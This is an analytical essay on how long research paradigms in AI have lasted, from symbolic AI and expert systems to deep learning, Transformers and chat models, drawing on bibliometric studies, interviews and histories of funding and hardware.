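Symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, dominated the field from the 1950s until the 1990s. Vasant Dhar writes in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* that research in the late 1950s and 1960s focused mostly on search, in which programs played games by working through possible moves. Search gave little insight into tasks such as medical diagnosis, which depend on knowing a lot about the world.

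Expert systems supplied that knowledge. Mycin, for example, reasoned about blood diseases. Dhar dates expert systems from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Progress stalled because a system could take specialists and programmers years or even decades to build, and it became brittle as it grew. Expert systems declined gradually. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) reproduces a chronology in which the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and expert systems were slowly reaching the bottom in 1993.

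In statistical learning, people no longer wrote the rules, but they still had to describe each example as a set of features, such as "inflammation" in an MRI scan. Popular methods included support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one fact depends on others.

Deep learning, in which networks learn their own features, removed most of this work, first in image recognition and a few years later in language research. According to Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017), deep learning reached the main language conferences in full force in 2015.

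Most language systems at the time used recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. The Transformer replaced them in most language research within a few years.

Until about 2018, researchers usually trained a separate language model for each task, using labelled examples. They then moved to pre-training followed by task-specific training. Google's BERT, released in 2018, first learned to fill in words hidden from ordinary text, and researchers then trained it further for a particular task, such as finding people's names in news reports.

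With a general chat model, users describe the task in words and seldom have to train anything. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this could work, and this approach became the normal way to use a language model after ChatGPT came out. Reasoning models followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1.

The dates in the table are approximate, and a range means that reasonable people put the boundary in different places.

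| Level | Approach | Start | End | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Symbolic AI | 1956 | 1990–2000 | 34–44 |
| Source of knowledge | Learning from data | 1990–2000 | Still running | 26–36 so far |
| Main approach | Search | Late 1950s | Late 1960s | About 10 |
| Main approach | Expert systems | Late 1960s | 1987–1993 | About 20–25 |
| Main approach | Statistical learning | 1990–2000 | 2012 (vision), 2015 (language) | 12–25 |
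| Main approach | Deep learning | 2012 (vision), 2015 (language) | Still running | 11–14 so far |
| Network design for language | Recurrent networks | 2015 | About 2019 | About 4 |
| Network design for language | Transformer | 2017–2019 | Still running | 7–9 so far |
| Training of language systems | A separate model for each task | 1990–2000 | About 2018 | 18–28 |
| Training of language systems | Pre-training, then task-specific training | 2018 | About 2022 | About 4 |
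| Training of language systems | General chat models | Late 2022 | Still running | About 4 so far |
| Training of language systems | Models trained to reason at length | September 2024 | Still running | About 2 so far |

The last two rows overlap because most reasoning models are also general chat models. It seems better to treat long reasoning as a refinement of chat models, since people still use the newer models in much the same way. Reasoning was also a topic of only about 1% of papers in 2025 by Khanbayov and Kurban's count, though many other papers must have used reasoning models without naming reasoning as their subject. If the chat era were instead taken to end in about 2025, when several developers had followed o1, it would have lasted two or three years.

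The largest uncertainty is when learning from data became dominant. Dhar dates its emergence to the late 1980s and 1990s, while Cristianini (2025), in *Toward Ever More Clever Machines*, places the adoption of data-driven methods in the late 1990s. The change is better documented in language research than in most subfields. Church cites an analysis of 16,500 papers that traced it to two papers from 1988. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall very few statistical papers at the field's main conferences in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. If the share changed steadily, statistical work reached half of the papers in about 1995, seven years after the two 1988 papers.

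### One technique a decade

The best-known estimate of how often AI changes direction comes from counting words in paper abstracts. For *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), *MIT Technology Review* downloaded the abstract of every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, from the section's beginning in 1993 to 18 November 2018, and tracked how often particular words appeared each year.

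The analysis found that machine learning displaced knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems, in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Neural networks rose from the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning gained ground in the last few years of the data. Of the hundred most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those whose use fell most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those whose use grew most.

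Hao concluded that nearly every decade had belonged to a different technique:

- neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s
- various symbolic approaches in the 1970s
- knowledge-based systems in the 1980s
- Bayesian networks in the 1990s
- support vector machines in the 2000s
- neural networks again in the 2010s

The word count supports only the last entry in this list, since neural networks pulled clearly ahead in the 2010s. It has no data from before 1993, so the first three entries must rest on other evidence. For the 1990s and 2000s, the magazine counted the share of papers that mentioned each of five types of method, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Hao described the result as steady competition between them, which does not sound like one technique dominating the 1990s and another the 2000s.

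Giving each technique a calendar decade also guarantees it a lifetime of about ten years. The list separates symbolic approaches from knowledge-based systems, although knowledge-based systems are a kind of symbolic approach. It also separates Bayesian networks from support vector machines, although both are forms of statistical learning. Merging each pair gives two periods of twenty years, close to the lifetimes in the table above.

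Like any count of words, this one can make a burst of interest look like a new dominant paradigm. Mentions of reinforcement learning rose sharply after AlphaGo, a program trained partly in this way, beat a professional Go player in October 2015. But the topic's share of the papers that Khanbayov and Kurban counted barely changed between 2017 and 2025. Reinforcement learning became important in training language models, but researchers never organised nearly as much of their work around it as around neural networks.

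arXiv is an imperfect sample too. As Hao acknowledged, it held only a fraction of each year's research, and the kinds of researcher who post papers there have changed. Cristianini avoided that difficulty by studying the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. He used it to examine the move to data-driven methods in Kuhn's terms. A single conference series gives a more consistent record, though its reviewers can keep out a new approach for years, which would make the old one seem to last longer.

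### The forecast that deep learning would soon end

In the same article, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that the 2020s should be no different from earlier decades. Hao took this to mean that the era of deep learning might soon end.

Deep learning hasn't been replaced. It had dominated image recognition for about six years when the article appeared, and by late 2026 it has done so for fourteen. The two large surges in Khanbayov and Kurban's conference data, language models and diffusion models, are both forms of deep learning, as are all the leading general-purpose models. The decade has a few years left, but a replacement in 2029 would hardly count as "soon" for a forecast made in January 2019.

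The forecast had some historical basis. Church and Liberman describe three waves of enthusiasm for neural networks. The first began in 1958 with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that could learn its own weights, and faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised it in a 1969 book. Interest returned in 1986, with an effective way to train networks of several layers, and declined during the 1990s as statistical methods gave better results. Each of these two waves lasted roughly a decade. The third was seven years old in 2019, counting from the 2012 ImageNet contest.

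Two earlier waves are very little evidence, though, and neural networks were not the field's dominant approach during most of either. The second wave also ended when researchers had something better to move to, whereas in 2019 they had not agreed on a successor to deep learning.

The failed forecast is only weak evidence against an average lifetime of ten years. Suppose that paradigms end at random, with the same chance of ending each year whatever their age. If the average lifetime is L years, the chance of surviving another t years is

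P = exp(−t/L).

Deep learning had a 46% chance of surviving the roughly 7.8 years from January 2019 to late 2026 if L = 10, but only a 2% chance if L = 2. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against the short end of the two-to-ten-year range, at least for an approach as broad as deep learning.

Domingos's forecast is more accurate for methods within deep learning. In January 2019, a language researcher would typically have trained a recurrent network, or the newly released BERT, for one task at a time. Hardly anyone building a leading language system works that way now. Domingos was right to expect that the leading techniques would soon be replaced, but the techniques that replaced them also use deep neural networks.

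### A swing every twenty years

Church proposed a slower cycle for language research. He divided researchers into rationalists, who start from a theory of how language works, and empiricists, who start from large amounts of text. By his account, empiricism was strong in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s. He suggested that rationalism might return in the 2010s.

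Church's evidence is strong for one of these changes. Two people independently surveyed papers from meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society in language research, and both found a dramatic shift towards empiricism. The longer swing is much less certain. Church says he drew its curve to make a point, whereas the line for the later shift is fitted to data. He also notes a reviewer's objection that a regular swing would put a peak of rationalism in the 1930s, when rationalists and empiricists were both prominent.

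The suggestion of a return to theory was based on a real weakness in the methods of 2011. Many systems predicted the next word using n-grams, which are short runs of words. A system that looks at only the previous two words will struggle to choose "are" over "is" in "the keys to the old cabinet are", because "keys" is too far back. Church thought his generation had solved most of the problems such simple methods could handle, and that the next generation would need a better account of how distant words relate.

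Ten years later, Church and Liberman reported that researchers had rebelled, but in favor of neural networks rather than rationalism. The Transformer's attention compares distant words directly, so researchers solved much of the problem Church had identified without returning to hand-written grammar.

Whether this ended a paradigm depends on how one classifies deep learning. Church and Liberman list it as a third period of empiricism. By that count, data-led work has dominated language research for about 31 years, since about 1995, well beyond the expected time for a swing back. But they also point out that probability faded into the background with deep learning, much as logic had done earlier. If deep learning is a separate paradigm, statistical methods dominated from about 1995 to 2015, or about 20 years.

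They later regretted the pendulum metaphor, because researchers with different approaches have always worked alongside one another, and the same person may contribute to several. A small community is usually already working on the next dominant approach, as one was on neural networks in the early 2000s. This makes it harder to date a paradigm's beginning or end precisely, even when there is little doubt about which approach was most popular in a given decade.

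### Shorter eras in the language archive

The ACL Anthology, an archive of language research that goes back decades, allows a more detailed division. Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, used software to identify the topics of its papers from 1980 to 2008. They then looked at which topics the same people worked on, and divided the field's history where these combinations changed:

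| Era | Description | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Early language processing | 9 |
| 1989–1994 | Evaluations sponsored by the US government | 6 |
| 1995–2001 | Transition | 7 |
| 2002–2008 | Integration of the modern field | At least 7 |

These eras all fit the two-to-ten-year claim, but they are not obviously paradigms. Their boundaries mark changes in which topics researchers combined, and researchers can start combining speech and translation, for example, without changing their methods or standards. The second era is characterised by a funding programme, and the third is described as a transition. The first and last eras are also incomplete, because the data cover only 1980 to 2008.

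*A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research* (Pramanick et al., 2023) used the same archive to study what causes such changes. It estimated causal links between tasks, methods, datasets and metrics, and found that new tasks and methods influenced research topics most, while metrics had very little influence. These findings are more relevant to why topics change than to how long a paradigm lasts.

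A change of method can also show up in what familiar words mean. Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022), in *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, studied 36,645 language-research papers from 1990 to 2019. They used BERT to turn each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers that reflects its context. For every word and every possible year, they compared the average list before that year with the average afterwards. In simplified form, the score was

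r = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / vᵢ

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th numbers in the two averages and vᵢ measures how much that number usually varies. The year with the highest score was the estimated date of the word's change in meaning. The full version also corrects for how often the word appears before and after each year.

The method found 2,910 changes. "Transducers", a term from work on the structure of language, changed in the late 1990s. "Representations", "network" and "decoder" changed between 2013 and 2017, and "attention" took on its technical meaning around 2015. These dates fit well with the arrival of deep learning at the main conferences. They also suggest the changeover took several years, so a paradigm's measured lifetime could differ by about four years depending on whether the measurement uses the start or the end of the changeover. The method gives each word only one date, so it would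 miss a second change in the same word.

### Changes every few years

Researchers in the field describe much faster changes. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees said new methods arrived every few years, and many called these changes paradigm shifts.

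Interviewees also described a common cycle. After an important paper, researchers rush to apply its method to every task they can find, because success is likely and nobody has published the result yet. One interviewee with a background in computer vision remembered that after AlexNet, every other paper seemed to fine-tune a similar network on some new dataset. Once these results stop being surprising, more researchers study the method's flaws or try to invent something different, and eventually one of them starts the next rush.

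In 2021, three years after BERT's release, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology cited it, though not all of them used it. According to Gururaja and colleagues, only two other papers had ever reached 20% in a single year. The paper that introduced the Transformer reached 27% in 2021, and one on GloVe, an earlier way of representing words as numbers, reached 21% in 2019.

The interviews show well how researchers experience change, but are less useful for measuring its speed. Gururaja and colleagues deliberately did not define "paradigm shift", and interviewees often used the term differently from Kuhn. They disagreed about whether writing better prompts for language models was a new paradigm or a way of exploiting the existing one. Some described larger cycles, in which the latest shift was to pre-trained models as a whole.

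The timing may also have mattered, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during the interviews. The sample included only people with at least three publications in the field, and most still worked in it. One interviewee mentioned colleagues from linguistics who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. People who leave after a change are likely to remember it as a bigger break than people who adapt do.

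*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes an even finer division, using "paradigm" for the way researchers set up a task. It distinguishes seven such set-ups and lists seven tasks that researchers had moved from one set-up to another. For example, a program that has to find names in "Ada Lovelace was born in London" could label each word as part of a name or not, answer the question "Which places does the text mention?", or write out a list that pairs each name with its type.

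Some of these changes look very fast, but the dates are those of example papers and don't show when most researchers switched. To decide whether one sentence follows from another, a 2017 system processed the two separately and compared them. A 2019 system joined them into one text and classified it, and in 2021 systems put a blank between them for a language model to fill with "yes", "no" or "maybe". For the analysis of sentence structure, the examples of newer set-ups include papers from 2015 and 2016, only a year or two after the 2014 example of the older one, so the old and new set-ups clearly coexisted. In the terms used so far, these were changes of technique, because researchers were still trying to do the same task and still counted a better score as success.

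### When the name stays the same

A paradigm can also change while its name stays the same. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, studied 7,650 papers from ten language conferences between 2020 and 2023. The share that mentioned language models at least once rose smoothly from 35% to 84%, or about five percentage points per conference. Someone who looked only at this share would see one approach steadily spreading, without a break.

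To see whether researchers were using the term differently, Zhu and Rzeszotarski calculated how often it would have appeared if only the number of papers on language models had changed. Papers at the first conference averaged 4.29 mentions, counting those with none. At the last one, the share of papers with any mention was 2.4 times as large, so the predicted average was about 10. The actual average was about 27, or 168% higher than predicted. Until 2021, the prediction had been accurate to within 10%.

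Over the same period, researchers drew more conclusions about "language models" in general but did not name a larger number of specific models, and at some of the later conferences they named significantly fewer. The kind of model they meant also changed. In 2020 it was often a model like BERT, which a researcher would download and train for one task. By the end of 2023 it could just as easily be ChatGPT, which a researcher would give instructions through a website or a paid API.

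The move from task-specific training to general chat models gave researchers new problems, such as how to word an instruction, and they had to find new ways to judge a model that was supposed to do almost anything. These changes are probably the best evidence that the move was more than a change of technique. Khanbayov and Kurban count papers from both periods in one growing category, so their data can't show when one approach replaced the other.

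### Does the two-to-ten-year claim hold?

Most of AI's dominant paradigms have lasted longer than ten years. Symbolic AI lasted more than thirty years and learning from data has lasted more than twenty-five, even if the date of the shift between them is chosen to make each period as short as possible. Among the main approaches, only the early work on search lasted about ten years. Expert systems and statistical learning both lasted longer, and deep learning has already passed ten years in vision and language.

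The claim fits recent changes within language research much better. Recurrent networks dominated for about four years, and so did pre-training followed by task-specific training. The Transformer is still within the range only because it is so new, and it will exceed the range if it remains dominant until the end of the decade.

Even at this level, the fit holds only from 2018 onward. Researchers trained a separate model for each task for about two decades, first with statistical methods and then with deep networks. Changes may have become more frequent since then, or they may only seem more frequent because people remember the recent past in more detail and divide it more finely.

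Some evidence supports a real increase in speed. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues recalled that the field spent about twenty years improving its scores at labelling words by part of speech, whereas new systems now master most benchmarks within a few years or even months. The number of people publishing at ACL venues also grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, which means many more researchers can work through the obvious uses of a new method.

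The level of detail in a history also matters, and may matter more. Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland looked closely at the 1980s and 1990s and found eras of six to nine years. Most general histories of AI leave out those changes, and they may eventually leave out the differences between BERT, ChatGPT and o1 too.

The effect of drawing more lines is easy to calculate. Dividing the period that each history covers by the number of paradigms or eras in it gives an average length, with the unfinished last one included:

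| Division | Period covered | Number | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI, then learning from data | 1956–2026 | 2 | 35 |
| Dhar's four paradigms | Late 1960s–2023 | 4 | About 14 |
| Hao's technique for each decade | Late 1950s–2018 | 6 | About 10 |
| Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland's eras | 1980–2008 | 4 | About 7 |

These averages differ by a factor of five, mostly because the historians counted changes of different sizes. The last row also covers only one subfield, which can change direction when the rest of AI does not.

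It is therefore reasonable to say that recent ways of building language systems have stayed in favour for two to ten years. That range is a poor guide to anything broader, and the evidence for it is two completed cases and the recollections of people who lived through them. Dhar puts all large pre-trained models into one paradigm. By that grouping, the paradigm that began with BERT in 2018 is already eight years old, and if it is still dominant in 2029, the range will be wrong for language systems too.

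## How a research community moves from one paradigm to the next

There are four common explanations of how a research community comes to replace its paradigm, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Results persuade researchers | Established researchers switch soon after strong evidence appears |
| Newcomers replace the old guard | Established researchers mostly carry on, and the change takes as long as newcomers need to outnumber them |
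| Money and hardware favour one approach | The change follows new funding or a new kind of chip, even if the idea is old |
| Shared benchmarks reveal a winner | Fields with a benchmark that everyone accepts change sooner, just after a clear win |

The 2012 ImageNet contest fits all four explanations. AlexNet's result was persuasive, the network ran on graphics processors, computer vision researchers already followed the contest, and most of the teams that used convolutional networks a year later were new to the contest. Knowing who switched and studying changes where some of these conditions were missing can help separate the explanations.

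### Planck's claim

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to the idea, rather than because the opponents change their minds.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying what happened to life science fields after a leading scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited.

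This suggests that a dominant scientist can discourage newcomers, but it doesn't suggest that established scientists can't change their minds. In geology, for example, senior scientists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors did, contrary to Planck's claim.

AI research grows so fast that newcomers can become the majority without any older researchers dying. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 5,000 in ten years, and only 400 of the original researchers remain. If every newcomer uses a new approach, its share will be 92% even if none of the 400 veterans switches, and 96% if half of them do. The approach's share therefore shows very little about whether veterans changed their minds.

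### Researchers who changed direction after AlexNet, and those who didn't

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed individual researchers through the rise of deep learning. They identified 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those two conferences until 2022.

For each year, the study measured how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar papers getting similar lists. The persistence score runs from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. The study measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among papers from the same conference and year, so a paper at the 60th percentile had more citations than 60% of them.

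The main analysis compared each researcher with the same person in other years, controlling for earlier performance and for the number and standing of co-authors. Before 2013, persistence made almost no difference to citation impact. Afterwards, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with impact about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with 0.28 more papers a year. The drop in impact was near zero until 2015 and reached about 2.8 points by 2022.

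Researchers who carried on as before published more, so they had something to gain from not changing. The most productive researchers also changed least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher. Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly, but this applies mostly to success measured by output. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in earlier impact was associated with an increase in persistence of less than one point.

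The study is weak evidence that persistence caused the lower impact, and it states that none of its methods identifies a causal effect. Among 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent members published about 0.84 more papers a year than their counterparts. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another check, the declining popularity of some topics accounted for about a fifth of the citation penalty.

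Persistence also doesn't measure resistance to deep learning. A researcher who already worked on neural networks in 2010 could score high by continuing to do so, while one who moved from one older statistical method to another would score low. Researchers whose earlier work was closest to deep learning were, if anything, slightly more persistent after 2013.

The study offers some evidence on whether a new paradigm spreads by persuading established researchers or by replacing them. In 2013, supporters of deep learning founded a new conference, ICLR. Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers in the study submitted papers to its first meeting, but they accounted for about two-thirds of the submissions and more than three-quarters of the accepted papers. A small group of insiders therefore did much of the early work of establishing the new paradigm. At ICML and NeurIPS, the share of first-time authors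 was not significantly higher just after 2013 than in other years, so there was no sudden influx of newcomers. The topics at both conferences gradually became more like ICLR's, which could reflect established researchers switching to deep learning, ordinary turnover or both.

### How benchmark contests prepared the field

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that contests made the rise of deep learning possible and then left the field narrower. They interviewed 45 people, searched archives, and analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

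Early AI researchers could not agree on what a good theory of intelligence should look like. Their main funder, the US military's research agency DARPA (at first called ARPA), gave large grants to a few leading groups and asked for little in return. Its officials often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how confident speakers looked at meetings.

In 1985, with only a small budget for speech recognition, DARPA's Allen Sears proposed a contest. Every team would build a system for the same task, the team whose system was most accurate on unseen data would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

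The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A team from Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written rules, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as sound produced by a hidden sequence of states, such as the sounds in a word. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each tends to sound like, then finds the words that best explain a new recording. BBN won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the hidden Markov model won decisively.

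The method dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". The contest's results were harder to dismiss because both sides had attempted the same task under the same rules. By 2012 computer vision researchers routinely settled arguments this way, so AlexNet's supporters did not have to persuade anyone that accuracy on unseen pictures mattered. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and suggests that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks such as ImageNet.

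However, benchmarks alone were not enough. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* traces them to the late 1950s and describes them as dormant in the 1970s. DARPA's money and authority gave researchers a reason to compete.

Koch and Peterson also blame benchmarks for the narrowing that followed. Many early machine-learning papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods could earn credit for needing little data. Tables that list only accuracy later replaced most of these plots. Once publication depended on beating the best score, a researcher's safest choice was to improve the leading method slightly. Papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while the number on rival methods stayed about level, so the rival methods' share fell.

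But researchers also competed on benchmarks in the 1990s and 2000s, when support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other methods were all popular. Koch and Peterson explain that scarce data and computing power kept these methods about equally accurate, and that reviewers still valued theory and efficiency. On this account, benchmarks reduce the variety of methods in a field only when one method can keep increasing its lead over the others.

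Benchmarks can also rank the wrong method first. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for judging research by its ideas, cites evidence that a model's lead often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. This is a serious problem when the margin is small, but it is a poor explanation for AlexNet's win, because the margin was wide and other teams repeated its success a year later.

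### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. The usual example is neural networks, which suit graphics processors.

A graphics processor, designed for video games, performs the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on another's result. A program that follows a chain of rules is harder to speed up this way, because each step may depend on the one before.

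If a share p of a method's work can run in parallel, and a new chip does that part n times faster, the whole method speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose two equally good methods each need 100 days of computing, and a new chip runs parallel work 100 times faster. If 95% of the first method's work can run in parallel but only half of the second's can, the first will take about 6 days on the new chip and the second more than 50. Researchers could then run about eight experiments with the first method in the time needed for one with the second, so they would probably improve it faster.

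The history of neural networks partly fits this account. According to Koch and Peterson, neural networks were out of favour by the early 2000s largely because they were slow and difficult to train, and custom parallel chips cost too much. In 2009, Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors could greatly speed up training. AlexNet's design was similar to that of LeCun's 1989 network, but graphics processors allowed it to be far larger. This was partly luck, since graphics processors had been developed to make video games look better.

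But hardware was only part of the reason neural networks succeeded. Banks were already using them to read cheques in the 1990s, before these chips existed, and AlexNet also depended on more than a million labelled pictures. A support vector machine in its standard form compares training examples in pairs, so doubling the data would quadruple the computation on any chip, and 1.2 million pictures make about 720 billion pairs. Simpler versions avoid this, and ImageNet teams used them, but with hand-designed features.

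Symbolic AI declined even though it had its own hardware, the Lisp machines. Hardware therefore seems to explain when neural networks became dominant better than why they did. The stronger claim, that another approach would have become dominant with different chips, is almost impossible to test because nobody built those chips.

### The dispute over *Perceptrons*

Neural networks had already lost one contest for support, in the 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a perceptron cannot do some simple tasks.

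The best-known example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w1 > t and w2 > t. Adding these gives

w1 + w2 > 2t ≥ t

so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights can avoid this.

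A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and a third switches on only if the first does and the second does not. Researchers in 1969 had no good general method for training such a network.

Mikel Olazaran (1996) questioned the usual account, in which Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) showed that neural networks were a dead end and researchers sensibly abandoned them. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, he argued that the book's proofs were open to different conclusions, and that the harshest one became the official view because symbolic AI researchers were gaining money and authority and needed to justify their position. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history of the debate.

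The dates of the funding fit Olazaran's reading. Koch and Peterson report that ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, much of it for Minsky's work, six years before the book appeared. Leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon continued to receive two or three million dollars a year. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, recalled that students of Minsky and a few others belonged to the "in" group. Koch and Peterson add that Minsky resented the publicity Rosenblatt received and disliked the lack of mathematical rigour in Rosenblatt's work.

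Money and reputation can't be the whole explanation, because the proofs were correct and networks with several layers were hard to train. But they probably had more influence because AI had no accepted contest in which perceptrons and symbolic programs could compete. Neural networks also lost their chief advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971, and a death like that can hold back a new idea.

### AI winters

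An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse. Koch and Peterson date the first to 1971–1974, when researchers in the United States and Britain were criticized for failing to keep large promises. DARPA protected the leading American groups. Feigenbaum remembered that its officials found the researchers' military justifications so poor that they wrote new ones themselves. Symbolic AI remained dominant, and the boom in expert systems came afterwards.

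The second winter, in the late 1980s, followed that boom. AI companies closed, unconditional grants became scarce, and many researchers left for industry. This time symbolic AI lost its position, because DARPA had begun to award money through contests and statistical methods were good enough to win them.

A loss of funding can weaken a paradigm without producing a new one. This happened in language research after John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, criticised machine translation in 1966 and speech recognition in 1969. Funding almost stopped from 1970 to 1986, apart from support for one more attempt with symbolic methods. Funding cuts can also hurt the rivals of the dominant approach, because they often depend on the same funders.

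Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model of such booms and busts. For a single technology, it tracks supply x, demand y and investment z:

x′ = bz − dx
y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
z′ = αxy − cz

The marks on the left indicate rates of change. Investment raises supply, and demand grows towards the market size u. Sales depend on both supply and demand, and they use up demand and attract new investment. The number α sets how strongly this happens, and b, c, d and r are fixed rates. With the paper's settings, a technology never takes off if α is below 0.001, settles at a steady level if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and cycles endlessly above that.

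They then linked each of ten technologies to five others, so that progress in one enlarged the market for its neighbours. With α at 0.001, strengthening these links from 0.001 to 0.005 turned a steady market into one with irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually fell to zero.

Roman and Bertolotti's model is not evidence of a coming collapse. They chose its numbers to show the kinds of behaviour it can produce, did not fit them to AI, and say that a winter is not inevitable. Their comparison of its cycles with trading in NFTs, a type of digital collectible, relies on a general resemblance. The model also leaves out competing ideas and evidence, so even if it correctly forecast a crash, it would not show whether researchers would change paradigm.

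Their advice is also hard to put into practice. They recommend slower investment and more knowledge sharing between technologies, but in their model, stronger links between technologies are one cause of busts. They suggest that open standards would still help by making the market less dependent on a few central technologies.

### A narrower field

AI research became more concentrated on certain topics after deep learning took over, at least up to 2020. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* summarises a study by Klinger and colleagues (2020), who identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million on arXiv and measured how evenly the AI papers were spread across topics.

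One simple way to measure this is the effective number of topics,

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. If ten topics have 10% of the papers each, N is 10. If one topic grows to 55% and the other nine have 5% each, N falls to 3.1.

Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of AI research in several ways. On every measure, diversity grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to decline in the mid-2010s, mainly because more of the research concerned a few topics related to deep learning.

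Companies took part in about 20% of the AI papers in 2020 and studied a narrower range of topics than universities did. The difference remained after allowing for how many papers each organisation published and when. Companies concentrated on deep learning for images and language, on ways to run it at large scale, and on uses such as search and advertising. They did less research on health and AI's effects on society. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, also studied a narrower range of topics than expected, and such universities were often the companies' main research partners.

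Papers with company authors also received more citations than others on the same topics, so companies may influence what everyone else studies. But the study can't show that companies caused the narrowing, because they may have invested in the methods that worked best. It also leaves out unpublished research and ends before the release of ChatGPT. The later growth in papers on language models suggests that concentration has continued, though that growth is a different measure from the study's.

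### Whether concentration delays the next change

Concentration could delay the next paradigm because fewer people work on alternatives. Neural networks were available in 2012 because a small group, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had kept working on them while most of the field preferred other methods. If they had switched too, hardly anyone would have been ready to combine the graphics processors and the labelled pictures when they arrived. A rival today would also have to compete with software and chips designed for neural networks. The OECD essay describes how success increases this kind of advantage by attracting investment in whatever makes the winning technology work better.

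Concentration could also speed up a change once a rival method has won. Researchers who share benchmarks, tools and a measure of success notice a better method quickly and know how to test it. Most ImageNet teams used convolutional networks within a year of AlexNet's win. A field divided into schools, as AI was in the 1960s, could argue for much longer. The OECD essay also acknowledges that concentrating on one approach may save effort otherwise spent on dead ends.

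These two arguments concern different stages, the wait for a successful rival and the time it takes to spread. Suppose 20 groups work on alternatives, each with a 1% chance of success per year, and a successful idea takes six years to spread. The average wait is about 5 years, and the whole change takes about 11. If concentration leaves only 5 groups but cuts the time to spread to two years, the wait rises to about 20 years and the total to about 22. In this example the longer wait outweighs the faster spread, because the change would take about 20 years even if adoption were instant.

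The result would be different if the number of groups had not fallen. AI research has grown so much that alternatives to deep learning can gain researchers while losing share. The five leading conferences published about eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. If alternatives had accounted for 10% of those papers in 2017 and 2% in 2025, the number of papers on them would still have risen by about 60%.

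The transition also depends on how different the next approach is. Researchers at Google, one of the companies that concentrated most on deep learning, invented the Transformer, which replaced recurrent networks. That concentration may well have helped, since the new design used the same chips and training methods. A rival to deep learning itself would have less to build on. It might also need very large, expensive tests to show that it works, and the companies best able to pay for them study the narrowest range of methods.

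## How long research programmes in AI alignment have lasted

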